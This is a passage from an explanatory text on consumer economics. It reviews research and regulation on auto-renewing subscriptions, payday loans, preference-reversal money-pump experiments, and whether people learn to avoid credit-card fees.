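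When the trial offer renewed automatically, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period than when it did not. Readers who think only about the trial, or who are sure they will cancel in time, should like both offers equally. Those who took the renewing offer were slow to leave, and for several months it produced more days of paid subscription, but this advantage was gone after about a year. Over almost two years, 23 percent fewer of the readers given the renewing offer had ever subscribed.

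Miller and colleagues estimate that between 35 and 55 percent of newspaper readers would cancel a subscription when they wanted to. Each month, the rest have an 81 to 85 percent chance of failing to cancel one they don't want. At 85 percent, a reader who doesn't care for the newspaper will pay for between five and six months of it on average, at a total cost of more than €150. A reader who knows she is likely to fail to cancel would therefore see a free trial as a bad deal, and Miller and colleagues estimate that 83 to 92 percent of the readers prone to this inertia knew it about themselves.

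That share depends on a model in which an inert reader either knows exactly how inert she is or thinks she isn't inert at all, and most people are probably somewhere in between. Some readers may also have refused the renewing offer because it made them distrust the newspaper, though the model is meant to allow for this. The estimated effect also differs between versions of the paper. In an April 2023 draft, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) put the fall in subscriptions at 24 percent and the fall in subscribers at 10 percent. Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, so the experiment is about a small group interested in paying for news.

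The newspaper study's results are compatible with those from the payment cards. By its estimates, naive readers were up to five times as common among people who took the automatically renewing trial as among readers in general, so a study that begins with subscribers will include mostly naive people. The newspaper could also have been misled by looking only at people who took a trial. Among them, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200 percent higher with automatic renewal. A manager who saw only that number would not know that the offer was driving readers away.

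Miller and colleagues suggest that a business that makes leaving easy might end up with more customers and more revenue. Their newspaper experiment supports only the claim about customers. Automatic renewal lost the newspaper many readers, but revenue per reader was about 2.5 cents higher with it, and by month 16 the difference was too uncertain to show which offer earned more. Since revenue was roughly the same, a publisher has no strong financial reason to give up automatic renewal. The newspaper also couldn't have gained much by aiming the offer at naive readers, because browsing history was of little use in predicting who they were.

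### Rules about cancelling

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026), the judges objected mainly because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* adds that the court also thought the agency had exceeded its powers, a problem that would be harder to fix. The FTC started over in March 2026 by asking for public comments, but it seems not to have published a draft of a new rule by early October.

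Until one does, the FTC relies on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. This law requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a subscription, get the customer's consent before charging her, and give her a "simple" way to stop the payments, but it doesn't define "simple." Duarte (2026), in *FTC Reopens The "Click-to-Cancel" Debate*, reports that the FTC received more than 100,000 complaints about subscriptions and similar practices in five years.

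Mondaq's *FTC And State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices* lists the main cases. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle charges that it tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to leave. Instacart agreed to refund $60 million over free trials that turned into paid memberships, and the education company Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million over its cancellation process. In December 2025 the FTC and 21 states accused Uber of making customers take at least 12 steps to cancel Uber One, and up to 32 if their next payment was less than 48 hours away. In January 2026 the FTC also sued JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service.

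Some local governments have gone ahead without the FTC. A New York City rule due to start on October 1, 2026, requires companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). An EU directive that applies from June 2026 requires online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract, but only for the period when buyers may change their minds, normally 14 days. Germany has required a cancellation button for most online subscriptions since 2022.

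An easy exit helps people who have decided to leave. If Einav and colleagues are right that most unwanted subscriptions continue because subscribers don't think about them, a reminder or a forced choice should help more. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for an easy exit and reminders, including one before a trial turns into a paid subscription. The government planned to start those rules in spring 2026 but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

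## Are payday borrowers exploited, or do they know what they are doing?

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States it typically costs $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, calculate that this is an annual rate of 391 percent. Someone who borrowed $100 and renewed the loan every two weeks for a year would pay $391 in interest and still owe the $100. A borrower needs identification, proof of income and a post-dated check for the loan plus the fee. The lender does little to verify that the borrower can afford it.

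In Indiana, where Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment, the law allows a little less than 15 percent on the part of a loan above $250, and the main lenders all charge the maximum. On a loan of $373, the average in their sample, the fee is about $53. A borrower who can't spare $426 on payday can repay the loan anyway and immediately borrow another $373, which leaves her $53 poorer and in debt for another two weeks. After repaying the seventh loan, she has paid slightly more in fees than she first borrowed.

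The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that more than 80 percent of payday loans in 2011 and 2012 were followed by another within 30 days. At the lender in the Indiana experiment, 80 percent of loans in 2017 were followed by another within eight weeks, usually for the same amount. These figures count loans, not borrowers, so someone who borrows ten times in a row counts ten times. Only 3 percent of the lender's loans ended in default, but 16 percent of unbroken series of loans did, so the average series must have been about five loans long. At Indiana prices, five loans of $373 cost $267 in fees.

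### Do borrowers expect to borrow again?

Heidhues and Strack have shown that the timing of renewals and defaults can't settle whether payday borrowers are making a mistake, even though a long series of loans looks like evidence of one, especially if it ends badly. Skiba and Tobacman (2008) had earlier found that more than half of payday borrowers defaulted on a loan within a year. In their model, only naive borrowers renew many times and then default, because anyone who foresaw the default would have stopped paying earlier and saved the fees. But a borrower whose income occasionally jumps might sensibly renew while she waits for a good month, then default when it doesn't come.

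A better approach is to ask borrowers what they expect and then see what happens. Mann (2013) did this in *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* and found that about 60 percent predicted the date they would finally be out of debt to within three days. His survey covered one lender in five states and left out anyone who had borrowed in the previous 30 days.

According to the CFPB's account in the Federal Register (2020), borrowers who stayed in debt for a long time had often predicted badly how long it would last, and none of those whose series of loans lasted more than 200 days had given a numerical estimate. Consumer groups take this as evidence that the worst-off borrowers don't expect to be in debt for so long. But any group chosen for its bad outcomes will tend to look too optimistic afterwards, even if everyone's forecast was reasonable at the time. Comparing the average forecast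 with the average outcome for all borrowers is a fairer test.

An experiment that Allcott and colleagues published in 2022 allows that comparison. Early in 2019, they surveyed customers at 41 of a large lender's stores in Indiana, asking how likely they were to take another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. Indiana lenders must report every loan to a state database, so the researchers could check these predictions against actual borrowing. Of the 13,191 people who borrowed on the survey days, 1,205 took part and gave usable answers. Their incomes, credit scores and loan sizes were similar to those of the other borrowers.

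On average, payday borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70 percent. Among those offered no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent did, so the average forecast was four points too low. Allcott and colleagues also asked 103 researchers, regulators and other experts to guess the borrowers' average forecast, after telling them that about 70 percent actually borrowed again. The experts' average guess was 40 percent, so they expected borrowers to underestimate the figure by about 30 points.

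Only the newest customers came close to what the experts expected. Those who had taken at most three loans from the lender in the past six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The other three-quarters, who had borrowed more, were right on average.

### Seeing the pattern and continuing it

A borrower who predicts her behaviour correctly may still wish it were different. To measure this, Allcott and colleagues asked customers how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a $100 reward for taking no payday loans for eight weeks. Each customer had a small chance of getting what she chose, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

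The average customer expected a 30 percent chance of staying out of debt without the reward and a 50 percent chance with it. Suppose she is indifferent to risk and has no present bias. In the 30 percent of cases where she would have stayed out of debt anyway, she gets $100 without giving anything up, which adds $30 to the reward's average value. In another 20 percent of cases, she gives up a loan worth between nothing and $100 to her. If those loans are worth $50 to her on average, she gains an average of $50 each time, which adds $10. The reward is therefore worth $40 to her.

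Borrowers actually valued the reward at $52. They also valued a coin toss for $100 at only $42, so they disliked risk and should have valued an uncertain reward at less than $40. The most likely explanation is that they would pay to make themselves borrow less. When asked directly, 54 percent said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and 10 percent said they wouldn't like it at all.

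Allcott and colleagues estimate that borrowers on average give the future between 0.74 and 0.83 of the weight they give the present. The estimate is about 0.7 for the newest customers, who expect to be more patient than they are. It is between 0.75 and 0.86 for the rest, who are aware of how impatient they are. Experience seems to correct borrowers' beliefs about their present bias without removing the bias.

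Someone can foresee this and still renew. Suppose a borrower owes $115 and gives later payments three-quarters of their weight. (As with the printer, money stands in for the pain of paying.) She can pay $115 today, or pay $15 to renew and $115 next payday, which feels like $101.25, so she renews. A naif makes the same choice every payday, like the gym member who keeps putting off cancelling. A sophisticate takes her future renewals into account. Renewing twice before she repays feels like $112.50, which is still better than paying now, but renewing three times feels like $123.75, so she renews at most twice.

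Real borrowers also have good and bad months, which lead even consistent people to borrow again. Allcott and colleagues simulated borrowers with varying needs who take out loans of about $400:

| Simulated borrower | Chance of borrowing again | Average total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Has no present bias | 42 percent | $488 |
| Has present bias and knows it | 76 percent | $592 |
| Has present bias and doesn't know it | 85 percent | $724 |

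Full self-knowledge lowers the chance of borrowing again by nine points. Getting rid of the bias itself would lower it by another 34.

*Time to Repay or Time to Delay* (Carter, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also points to present bias. It examined a lender whose rules gave some borrowers seven days to repay and others 20 days, which included an extra payday, for the same charge. The borrowers with more time did not repay more.

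The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on forecasts. Allcott and colleagues compared new and experienced customers at one point in time, rather than following the same borrowers as they gained experience. The lender turns away people with unpaid loans, so the worst forecasters may be missing from the experienced group because they defaulted. Adjusting for income, credit score and loan size hardly changed the result, but those adjustments wouldn't remove this problem.

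What borrowers learned also seems to have been narrow. They expected the $100 reward to cut their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual drop was about four, and experienced customers were as wrong about this as new ones. Someone who gave up $52 for the reward would have earned $30 on average, and people claimed fewer than half of the $100 gift cards they had earned. So a company that sold payday borrowers help with self-control could exploit them too.

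### Adding up the fees

In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) tested whether information would change what borrowers do by printing messages on the cash envelopes at a national chain of payday lenders. One message added up the dollar fees over several pay cycles and compared them with the fees on other kinds of credit. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third described how long people typically take to repay.

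All three messages reduced borrowing. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* that the message about dollar fees cut borrowing by $55 per pay cycle, or 23 percent. The message about interest rates cut it by $38, and the one about repayment times cut it by $28. Bertrand and Morse also report that adding up the fees reduced the take-up of new loans by 11 percent over the next four months.

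The large lenders in Indiana already post their charges in dollars and as an annual rate. If that is typical, many borrowers could see what two weeks cost but had not worked out the total over repeated loans, like the printer buyer who never added up the cost of ink. This is compatible with the accurate forecasts in Indiana, because Allcott and colleagues asked whether people would borrow again, not how many times or at what total cost. Some borrowers don't know the price of even a single loan. In a study of 109 people in New Mexico, which consumer groups cited to the CFPB, nearly a fifth couldn't say what their loan cost in dollars and nearly 40 percent got it wrong.

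*Disclosure 2.5*, a 2013 post on the legal blog Credit Slips, objected that the envelope experiment held lenders' behaviour fixed. Lenders who had to print such messages permanently might find ways to counter them. But Texas later introduced similar disclosures statewide, and Burke, Leary and Wang found that these also had a material effect. Still, an 11 percent reduction leaves about nine out of ten loans going ahead, as one would expect if most borrowers are short of cash or present-biased rather than misinformed.

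### Do high prices mean high profits?

Payday lenders appear to make modest profits, even at a rate of 391 percent. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that put lenders' profit margins before tax at less than 9 percent. Bad loans made up 25 percent of costs, and operating costs another 62 percent. Of a $15 fee, about $8.50 would therefore go to running the business, $3.40 to covering bad loans, $1.80 to other costs and at most $1.35 to profit. The estimate is old and comes from a single firm, but we would expect low margins in a business that is easy to enter.

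Easy entry can keep lenders' profits low without lowering the price of a loan. Nearly 80 percent of the New Mexico borrowers hadn't compared loan terms, and they mostly chose a lender because its store was convenient. A lender therefore gains more by opening another branch than by cutting its fee, and each new branch adds rent and wages while the total number of customers stays the same. In one state where new rules closed many payday stores, the median distance between stores outside metropolitan areas rose from 0.2 miles to 13.9 miles. Before the rules, competition may have led lenders to spend their fee revenue on stores almost next door to each other. A bank can return its overdraft revenue to customers through free accounts, but a payday lender has only one price, and cutting it attracts few customers.

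Low profits therefore don't rule out exploitation. The CFPB estimated in 2017 that a rule it had just written would stop only about 6 percent of existing borrowers from starting a new loan, yet would cut payday lenders' revenue by 71 to 76 percent. About two-fifths of that loss would have come from smaller loans and the rest from limits on repeat loans, so by this estimate more than 40 percent of lenders' revenue depended on repeat loans that the rule would have prevented.

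### Should we call the loans predatory?

Consumer groups say that lenders advertise the loan as a bridge to the next payday, then encourage customers to renew the full amount instead of offering a repayment plan. This fits the definition of exploitation well for new borrowers, because they underestimate how often they will renew and the lender earns more from that mistake.

Defenders of the industry reply that borrowers have few better options. *Ending Payday Lending Would Harm Consumers* (Miller, 2016), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that federal limits would cut off credit to the people who need it most. A $15 fee saves a borrower money if it prevents a bounced check, for which a bank may charge $30, but if she renews the loan twice, she pays $45 in fees.

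Experienced borrowers are harder to classify. They know they will probably borrow again, so the lender profits from their lack of self-control rather than from a false belief about future borrowing. They recognize this lack of self-control and would pay to overcome it. Whether the loans harm them depends on whether we judge by what they wanted when they planned to repay or by what they want on payday. Allcott and colleagues judge by the earlier plan and still find that the loans do most borrowers more good than harm.

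They reach this conclusion by simulating different policies. Each figure below shows how much borrowers benefit from payday loans, as a percentage of what people without present bias would gain under a $500 loan limit. The ranges depend on how strongly demand responds to price.

| Policy | Borrowers as measured | Borrowers as the experts imagined them |
|---|---|---|
| $500 limit on loan size | 89 to 96 | 47 to 81 |
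| Same, plus a limit on repeat loans | 93 to 97 | 88 to 96 |
| $400 limit on loan size | 80 to 89 | 47 to 76 |
| Ban that pushes borrowers to loans at $25 per $100 | 75 to 90 | 26 to 72 |

A ban that left borrowers with no substitute would eliminate their benefit. The limit on repeat loans helps a little if borrowers understand their own behavior, and a great deal if the experts were right. It would reduce the benefit to perfectly consistent borrowers by less than 1 percent. The limit is therefore a good choice for a government that doesn't know which kind of borrower it is dealing with, although it doesn't help in every version of the model. The simulation assumes that borrowers haven't overlooked cheaper credit and that they don't start a new series of loans after the limit ends the old one.

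### What the rules say now

By 2019, 18 states had effectively banned payday lending. The CFPB's 2017 rule would have required lenders nationwide to check that a customer could afford to repay, or else to offer only a short series of shrinking loans, with a 30-day pause after three loans in a row. In July 2020, before lenders had to comply, the bureau revoked these requirements. It argued that they would eliminate most payday loans, and that Mann's survey was too weak to justify doing so. Consumer groups replied that revoking the requirements was just as drastic and needed equally strong evidence.

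A smaller part of the rule survives. After two failed attempts in a row to withdraw a payment, the lender needs the borrower's permission to try again (Cohen, *Payday and car-title lenders must stop pulling payments*). It took effect on March 30, 2025, but the CFPB had announced two days earlier that it would not make enforcement a priority (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule*, 2025). The law firm Goodwin counted five enforcement actions over payday and similar loans in 2025, down from 15 the year before, and states brought four of the five (*Payday and Small-Dollar Lending*, 2026).

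In July 2026 the bureau confirmed plans to reconsider what is left of the rule, as reported in National Law Review's *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (2026). It expected to publish a proposal as early as that month, but apparently had not done so by early October. Limits on repeat loans are therefore up to the states, and most state limits are too weak to have much effect. Indiana, for example, makes borrowers wait seven days after five loans in a row, which is less than the time between most people's paydays.

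## Do people become more consistent after being exploited?

Experienced payday borrowers could predict their own borrowing and new ones couldn't, but the two groups were different people, so we can't be sure that experience caused the difference. A laboratory gives a cleaner test, because an experimenter can find people with inconsistent preferences, use the inconsistency to take money from them, and see what the same people do next.

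### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Most of these experiments use a contradiction that psychologists call preference reversal. In one example, a safe bet gives an 81 percent chance of £4 and a long shot gives a 19 percent chance of £18, so they pay £3.24 and £3.42 on average. Many people choose the safe bet when they can have only one, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each is worth.

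Suppose a woman takes the safe bet, then says that the long shot is worth £5 to her and the safe bet £3. If she means it, she likes the long shot as much as £5, likes £5 more than £3, and likes £3 as much as the safe bet, so she should have taken the long shot. Her preferences are circular, like those of the woman with the three printers.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported such reversals in 1971, and *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the research that followed. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real payoffs, people took the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32 percent of choices, and did the opposite in only 5 percent. They found the same thing among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott then ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*,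 hoping to discredit the finding. Even when people played for real money, about 70 percent of those who took the safe bet priced the long shot higher.

Carelessness would be unlikely to produce so many more reversals in one direction than the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the prize, here £18, and then don't lower it enough to allow for the poor odds. People who are only choosing have no reason to start from the prize. On this account, the price people name for the long shot is the mistake, and their choice is closer to what they want.

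### Taking the money

A dealer who knew the woman's answers could sell her the long shot for £5, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for £3. She would then have no bet and £2 less than before. In practice she might refuse the first trade, because people often demand more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. Experimenters get around this by making people's answers binding.

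Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought trades of this kind into the study of preference reversal. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people whose prices for bets contradicted their choices between them through a cycle of trades that lost them money. According to the summary in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who faced the same bets again and lost money each time they reversed quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided exploitation when Chu and Chu gave them new pairs of bets.

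The lesson even carried over to situations where nobody could take their money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had learned to avoid reversals with real bets also avoided them with imaginary ones, including bets whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a 2007 experiment, Cherry and Shogren described money pumps to people using made-up examples, without taking any money from them, and the effect was much the same. So people can stop reversing after being shown how they would lose money, even if they haven't lost any.

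### Did their preferences change?

People in these experiments mainly stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the price they put on the long shot. If Lichtenstein and Slovic were right about the cause, lowering that price corrects the mistake. The woman who drops her price from £5 to £2.90 still takes the safe bet, and her prices now agree with her choice.

But she could also reach £2.90 by following a rule, such as "never ask much for a long shot," without thinking about what this one is worth to her. Cherry and Shogren found some sign of this, as people who had been through a money pump tended to give lower prices for unlikely prizes in general, even when there was no second bet to compare. Suppose the long shot is really worth £3.50 to her and she took the safe bet by mistake. Lowering her price to £2.90 makes her answers consistent, but she would now sell the bet for 60 pence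 less than it is worth to her. The experimenter can't tell whether this has happened, because nobody can observe what a bet is really worth to someone.

One participant in the early research preferred one of two bets but valued it at 400 points and the other at 550. The experimenter pushed hard for a price below 400 on the second bet, which would have removed the contradiction. The participant replied that this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less.

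Two experiments in which nobody was exploited suggest that some of the inconsistency comes from inexperience with the odds. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let people watch the bets being played before they answered, and the reversals went away. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* found that when people saw how their bets turned out, even without being paid, random error could account for the remaining contradictions.

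Ordinary trading may do much less to make people more consistent. Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell the two bets described above in groups of five or seven, with nobody running a money pump. Each auction ran for six rounds. The middle bid set the price, and after every round the students learned that price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets, and the researchers compared that choice with the prices from the first and sixth rounds.

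| Students who contradicted themselves | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Took the safe bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Took the long shot, asked more for the safe bet | 10 | 19 |
| Took the safe bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Took the long shot, bid more for the safe bet | 10 | 12 |

The lopsidedness shrank a little for selling prices and hardly at all for buying prices. The total number of contradictions rose slightly in both cases.

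Only some mistakes in an auction lose the bidder money, which may be part of the reason. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student but she bids £5. If the price turns out to be £4, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she gets the bet for less than it is worth to her, and if it is £6, she doesn't buy, so in both cases nothing seems wrong. She also never has to compare her bid with her choice between the bets, whereas a money pump would make her do so.

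Results looked more encouraging in an earlier experiment by Cox and Grether, where people's prices mostly agreed with their choices by the fifth round of auctions. But Loomes and colleagues point out that the sellers were also adjusting their prices towards the market prices they had just seen. In that kind of auction, the market price comes from the low end of sellers' asking prices, so a seller who merely copies it will lower her price for the long shot and appear to have learned to be more consistent.

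### Do experienced traders make fewer mistakes?

Copying of market prices also complicates the evidence on the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In the auctions run by Loomes and colleagues, this gap narrowed over six rounds. By the end, it remained across all participants but was no longer distinguishable from zero among the students whose bids set the price. Since copying a price can't change the price itself, this is fairly good evidence that trading reduces the gap.

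Other experiments give reason for more caution, because the effect of experience depended on the auction rule. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler auctioned coffee mugs to groups of ten. When the second-best offer set the price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered theirs with experience, so the endowment effect seemed to fade. Both trends reversed when the ninth-best offer set the price, and the effect seemed to grow. If practice simply revealed what a mug was worth to people, the auction rule shouldn't have reversed these trends.

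At a sports card market, John List found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) also report considerable evidence that markets make people more rational. However, someone who gets attached to every card he owns is unlikely to become a busy trader, so comparing experienced and inexperienced traders may overstate the effect of experience. Experience doesn't remove every mistake either. List found professional card dealers who valued a set of cards less when it contained more cards.

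The endowment effect doesn't make anyone a money pump. A man who would pay £3 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than £5 can't lose money through repeated trades, because a dealer who sold him the mug for £3 would have to pay at least £5 to get it back. He loses by turning down good trades. If traders get over the endowment effect, it is probably because they notice profits they have been missing, which doesn't require anyone to have exploited them.

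### Learning about card fees, and forgetting

Credit-card fees are a better test of what exploitation does outside the laboratory, because the customer pays for her mistake and the bank keeps the money. Sumit Agarwal, who also worked on the study of the CARD Act, helped to follow about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from 2002 to 2004. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, estimate how often a typical customer paid each kind of fee as her account got older:

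| Share of accounts paying the fee in a given month | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42 percent | 27 percent | 8 percent |
| Late payment | 27 percent | 19 percent | 7 percent |
| Going over the credit limit | 11 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |

A late payment or a purchase over the limit cost $30 or $35. New customers paid about $14 a month across all three kinds of fees, and that amount fell by about 75 percent over four years.

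Customers seem to have learned from paying late fees. Someone who had paid a late fee was about 40 percent less likely than the average customer to pay one the next month, even though people who pay one fee tend to be more prone to fees than average. After a late fee, customers were also especially likely to send their next payment more than two weeks early.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this caution faded by 10 to 20 percent each month. At 10 percent, a little over a quarter would be left after a year, and at 20 percent, about 7 percent. In the data, a fee paid a year earlier made almost no difference. Two years after paying a fee, people were about 20 percent more likely than others to pay one, because by then only their greater underlying tendency to pay fees remained. Low-income customers lost half of their caution in a little over two months, while high-income customers took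 nearly six.

Customers also seem to have learned little about fees in general. Those who had just paid a late fee took care to pay on time, but paying one kind of fee reduced the chance of paying a different kind the next month by only 4 to 10 percent. In the money-pump experiments, by contrast, people applied what they had learned to new bets, although these looked much like the old ones.

The data count against several explanations, other than learning, for why customers paid less in fees over time. People may open a card when they are short of money and then recover, but credit scores hardly changed as accounts got older, and customers with plenty of unused credit showed the same decline in late fees. Customers also kept using the card after a fee. A difficult period lasting several months would have made fees cluster, but customers were less likely than usual to pay another fee right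 after paying one. Agarwal and colleagues still call their results suggestive correlations, because they couldn't see what customers knew or were thinking about.

The fees measured were also only part of the cost. Customers paid an average of $141 a year in fees and another $226 a year in extra interest, either on cash advances or because a late or over-limit payment had raised their rate. A $35 fee has its own line on the statement, but it takes more work to see that this month's interest is higher because of a payment missed in the spring.

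If customers forget because their attention wanders, a reminder should help even if it costs them nothing. *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2014) studied people who answered regular surveys about their finances, some of which happened to ask about overdrafts. People who got these questions were less likely to pay an overdraft fee that month, and those who answered several such surveys had fewer overdrafts for up to two years. They made fewer debit-card purchases and cancelled automatic withdrawals, but didn't keep more money in their accounts.

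This effect may have lasted longer than that of the Turkish bank's text messages because customers only have to cancel an automatic withdrawal once, after which they needn't keep thinking about overdrafts.

### How much could anyone extract?

People may also stay inconsistent because it costs them so little. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed a way to measure that cost in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Suppose that in one week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys six apples and five pears for $17. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys five apples and six pears, again for $17. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $16. She therefore seems to prefer the basket with more apples in the first week and the one with more pears in the second.

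A trader who could somehow deal at both weeks' prices would buy each basket when it cost $16 and sell it to her when she was paying $17. He would make $2 from a customer who spent $34, so her money-pump index is about 6 percent. For two purchases, the general formula is

index = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two baskets, and p₁ and p₂ are the two weeks' prices. For example, p₁·x₂ is the cost of the second basket at the first week's prices.

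Echenique and his co-authors applied the index to records of what households spent on food. They found many inconsistencies but few severe ones, so even this imaginary trader would have made little from most households. A real one would make less, because he can't trade at past prices. Some of the inconsistencies may not be mistakes, since a family may buy more apples one week to bake a pie.

Reversals over bets also cost people little. In many experiments, a participant names a price for a bet, and a computer or a dice roll then produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise she plays it. Suppose the offer is equally likely to be any amount up to $10, and she asks $4 for a bet that is worth $3 to her. She loses only if the offer falls between $3 and $4. That happens one time in ten and loses her 50 cents on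 average, so her mistake costs her about 5 cents per bet. If she asks $5, it costs her about 20 cents, because she is twice as likely to miss a good offer and loses twice as much when she does.

Glenn Harrison used this kind of reasoning to argue that participants had no reason to try harder. In one experiment, he estimated that inconsistency cost participants 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if that decision was the one that counted. Braga objects that this figure is a minimum, and that the true cost could easily be four times as high.

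Harrison then doubled the cost of a given mistake by halving the range of the random offers, and people reversed just as often. Braga's explanation is that most people didn't know the mistake was costing them anything. If so, raising the cost wouldn't help until it was big enough to notice.

British overdraft charges show that firms earn far larger sums from consumers, but banks can collect these from customers who merely forget about a charge or expect to avoid it. So the inconsistencies closest to a true money pump seem to cost consumers the least.

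### When do people learn from a loss?

People in the money-pump experiments lost money within minutes of giving their answers, could see that the answers had caused the loss, and had several chances to try again. The experimenter had no reason to hide any of this. Loomes and colleagues remark that ordinary people meet such an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks, and that they probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who turn up with an offer. Such a rule can protect people even if their preferences remain inconsistent.

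Most of the losses in consumer markets are harder to learn from.

| Loss | What the person sees | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory money pump | Money gone within minutes, because of her own answers | Every time she reverses | She quickly stops |
| Wrong bid in a repeated auction | Nothing, unless the price falls between her bid and the true value | Some rounds | Reversals persist |
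| Card fee | A named charge on the next statement | Several times a year | She is careful for some months |
| Unwanted subscription | A familiar payment among many others | Every month | She often keeps paying until her card is replaced |

Frequent payments aren't enough to make people more consistent. A subscriber pays every month, but each month is like the last, so nothing prompts her to act. Large payments aren't enough either. A $90 television warranty is a large purchase, but most buyers never need a repair, and they learn almost nothing from one working television about how often televisions break. A buyer who does need a repair will probably conclude that she was right to get the warranty. A buyer would have to buy dozens of televisions to learn the true odds from experience.

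Whether people learn from a loss also depends on who could point it out. An experimenter will explain a money pump, but a bank and its rivals may have nothing to gain by explaining a fee.

### A visible loss that people keep paying

On this account, people should learn quickly from a late-payment fee on a British credit card. In 2013 and 2014 the fee was £12, the highest the regulator allowed. It appeared on the statement, and the card company also wrote to the customer about it. A customer who kept forgetting to pay on time could be charged every month, and she could hardly mistake the reason. She could also lose a low introductory interest rate and damage her credit record.

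In *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (2019), Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues followed about 243,000 new cards from five companies. The share of cards with a late fee fell from 6 percent in the first month to 2.5 percent by the 23rd. This resembles the American results, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments, usually within a month or so of their first fee. Those who kept paying by hand had about a 20 percent chance of a late fee in every following month. About a quarter of the people who got a second fee then switched to automatic payment, and the rest were still late more than 20 percent of the time.

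These people didn't lack money. They used their cards about as much as those who switched, but used a smaller share of their credit limit (48 percent against 59) and repaid more each month (£260 against £185). The companies weren't hiding the remedy either, since automatic payment was free and every card had to offer it by law. However, people who switched tended to live in richer and better-educated areas.

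So a loss can be obvious, frequent and easy to trace, and still not change what people do. A customer who forgets to pay already knows about the fee, but she has to remember to pay on time every month, and having been charged before doesn't seem to help her do that. The people who solved the problem set up automatic payment once and no longer had to remember. In an early version of the study, Gathergood and colleagues wrote that consumers don't learn to avoid late fees. They dropped the word "learn" after referees objected that setting up automatic payment is a kind of learning.

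The British results don't directly contradict the American ones. Automatic payment wasn't yet common in the United States when Agarwal and colleagues collected their data, so most customers had to remember to pay to avoid a late fee. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that people who were good at remembering then may be the ones who would set up automatic payment now. That would leave only the forgetful paying by hand, which could explain why British customers don't show the temporary caution that American customers did.

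Most people who used automatic payment set it to the minimum the card company would accept. After they switched, the share of the balance they repaid each month fell from about 55 percent to about 28 percent. Gathergood and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the fall, but automatic payment could replace late fees with extra interest. A customer who is late one month in five pays about £29 a year in fees. If automatic payment leads her to owe an extra £200 all year at 18 percent interest, she pays £36 without getting a letter about it.

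## Why do consumers who keep losing money stay in the market?

British cardholders who kept paying by hand also kept paying late fees, even though they could see the loss every time. Competition might still get rid of such mistakes, without anyone learning from them, if the people who make them ran out of money. In this process, which economists call market selection, people who choose badly lose wealth, and with it their influence on the market.

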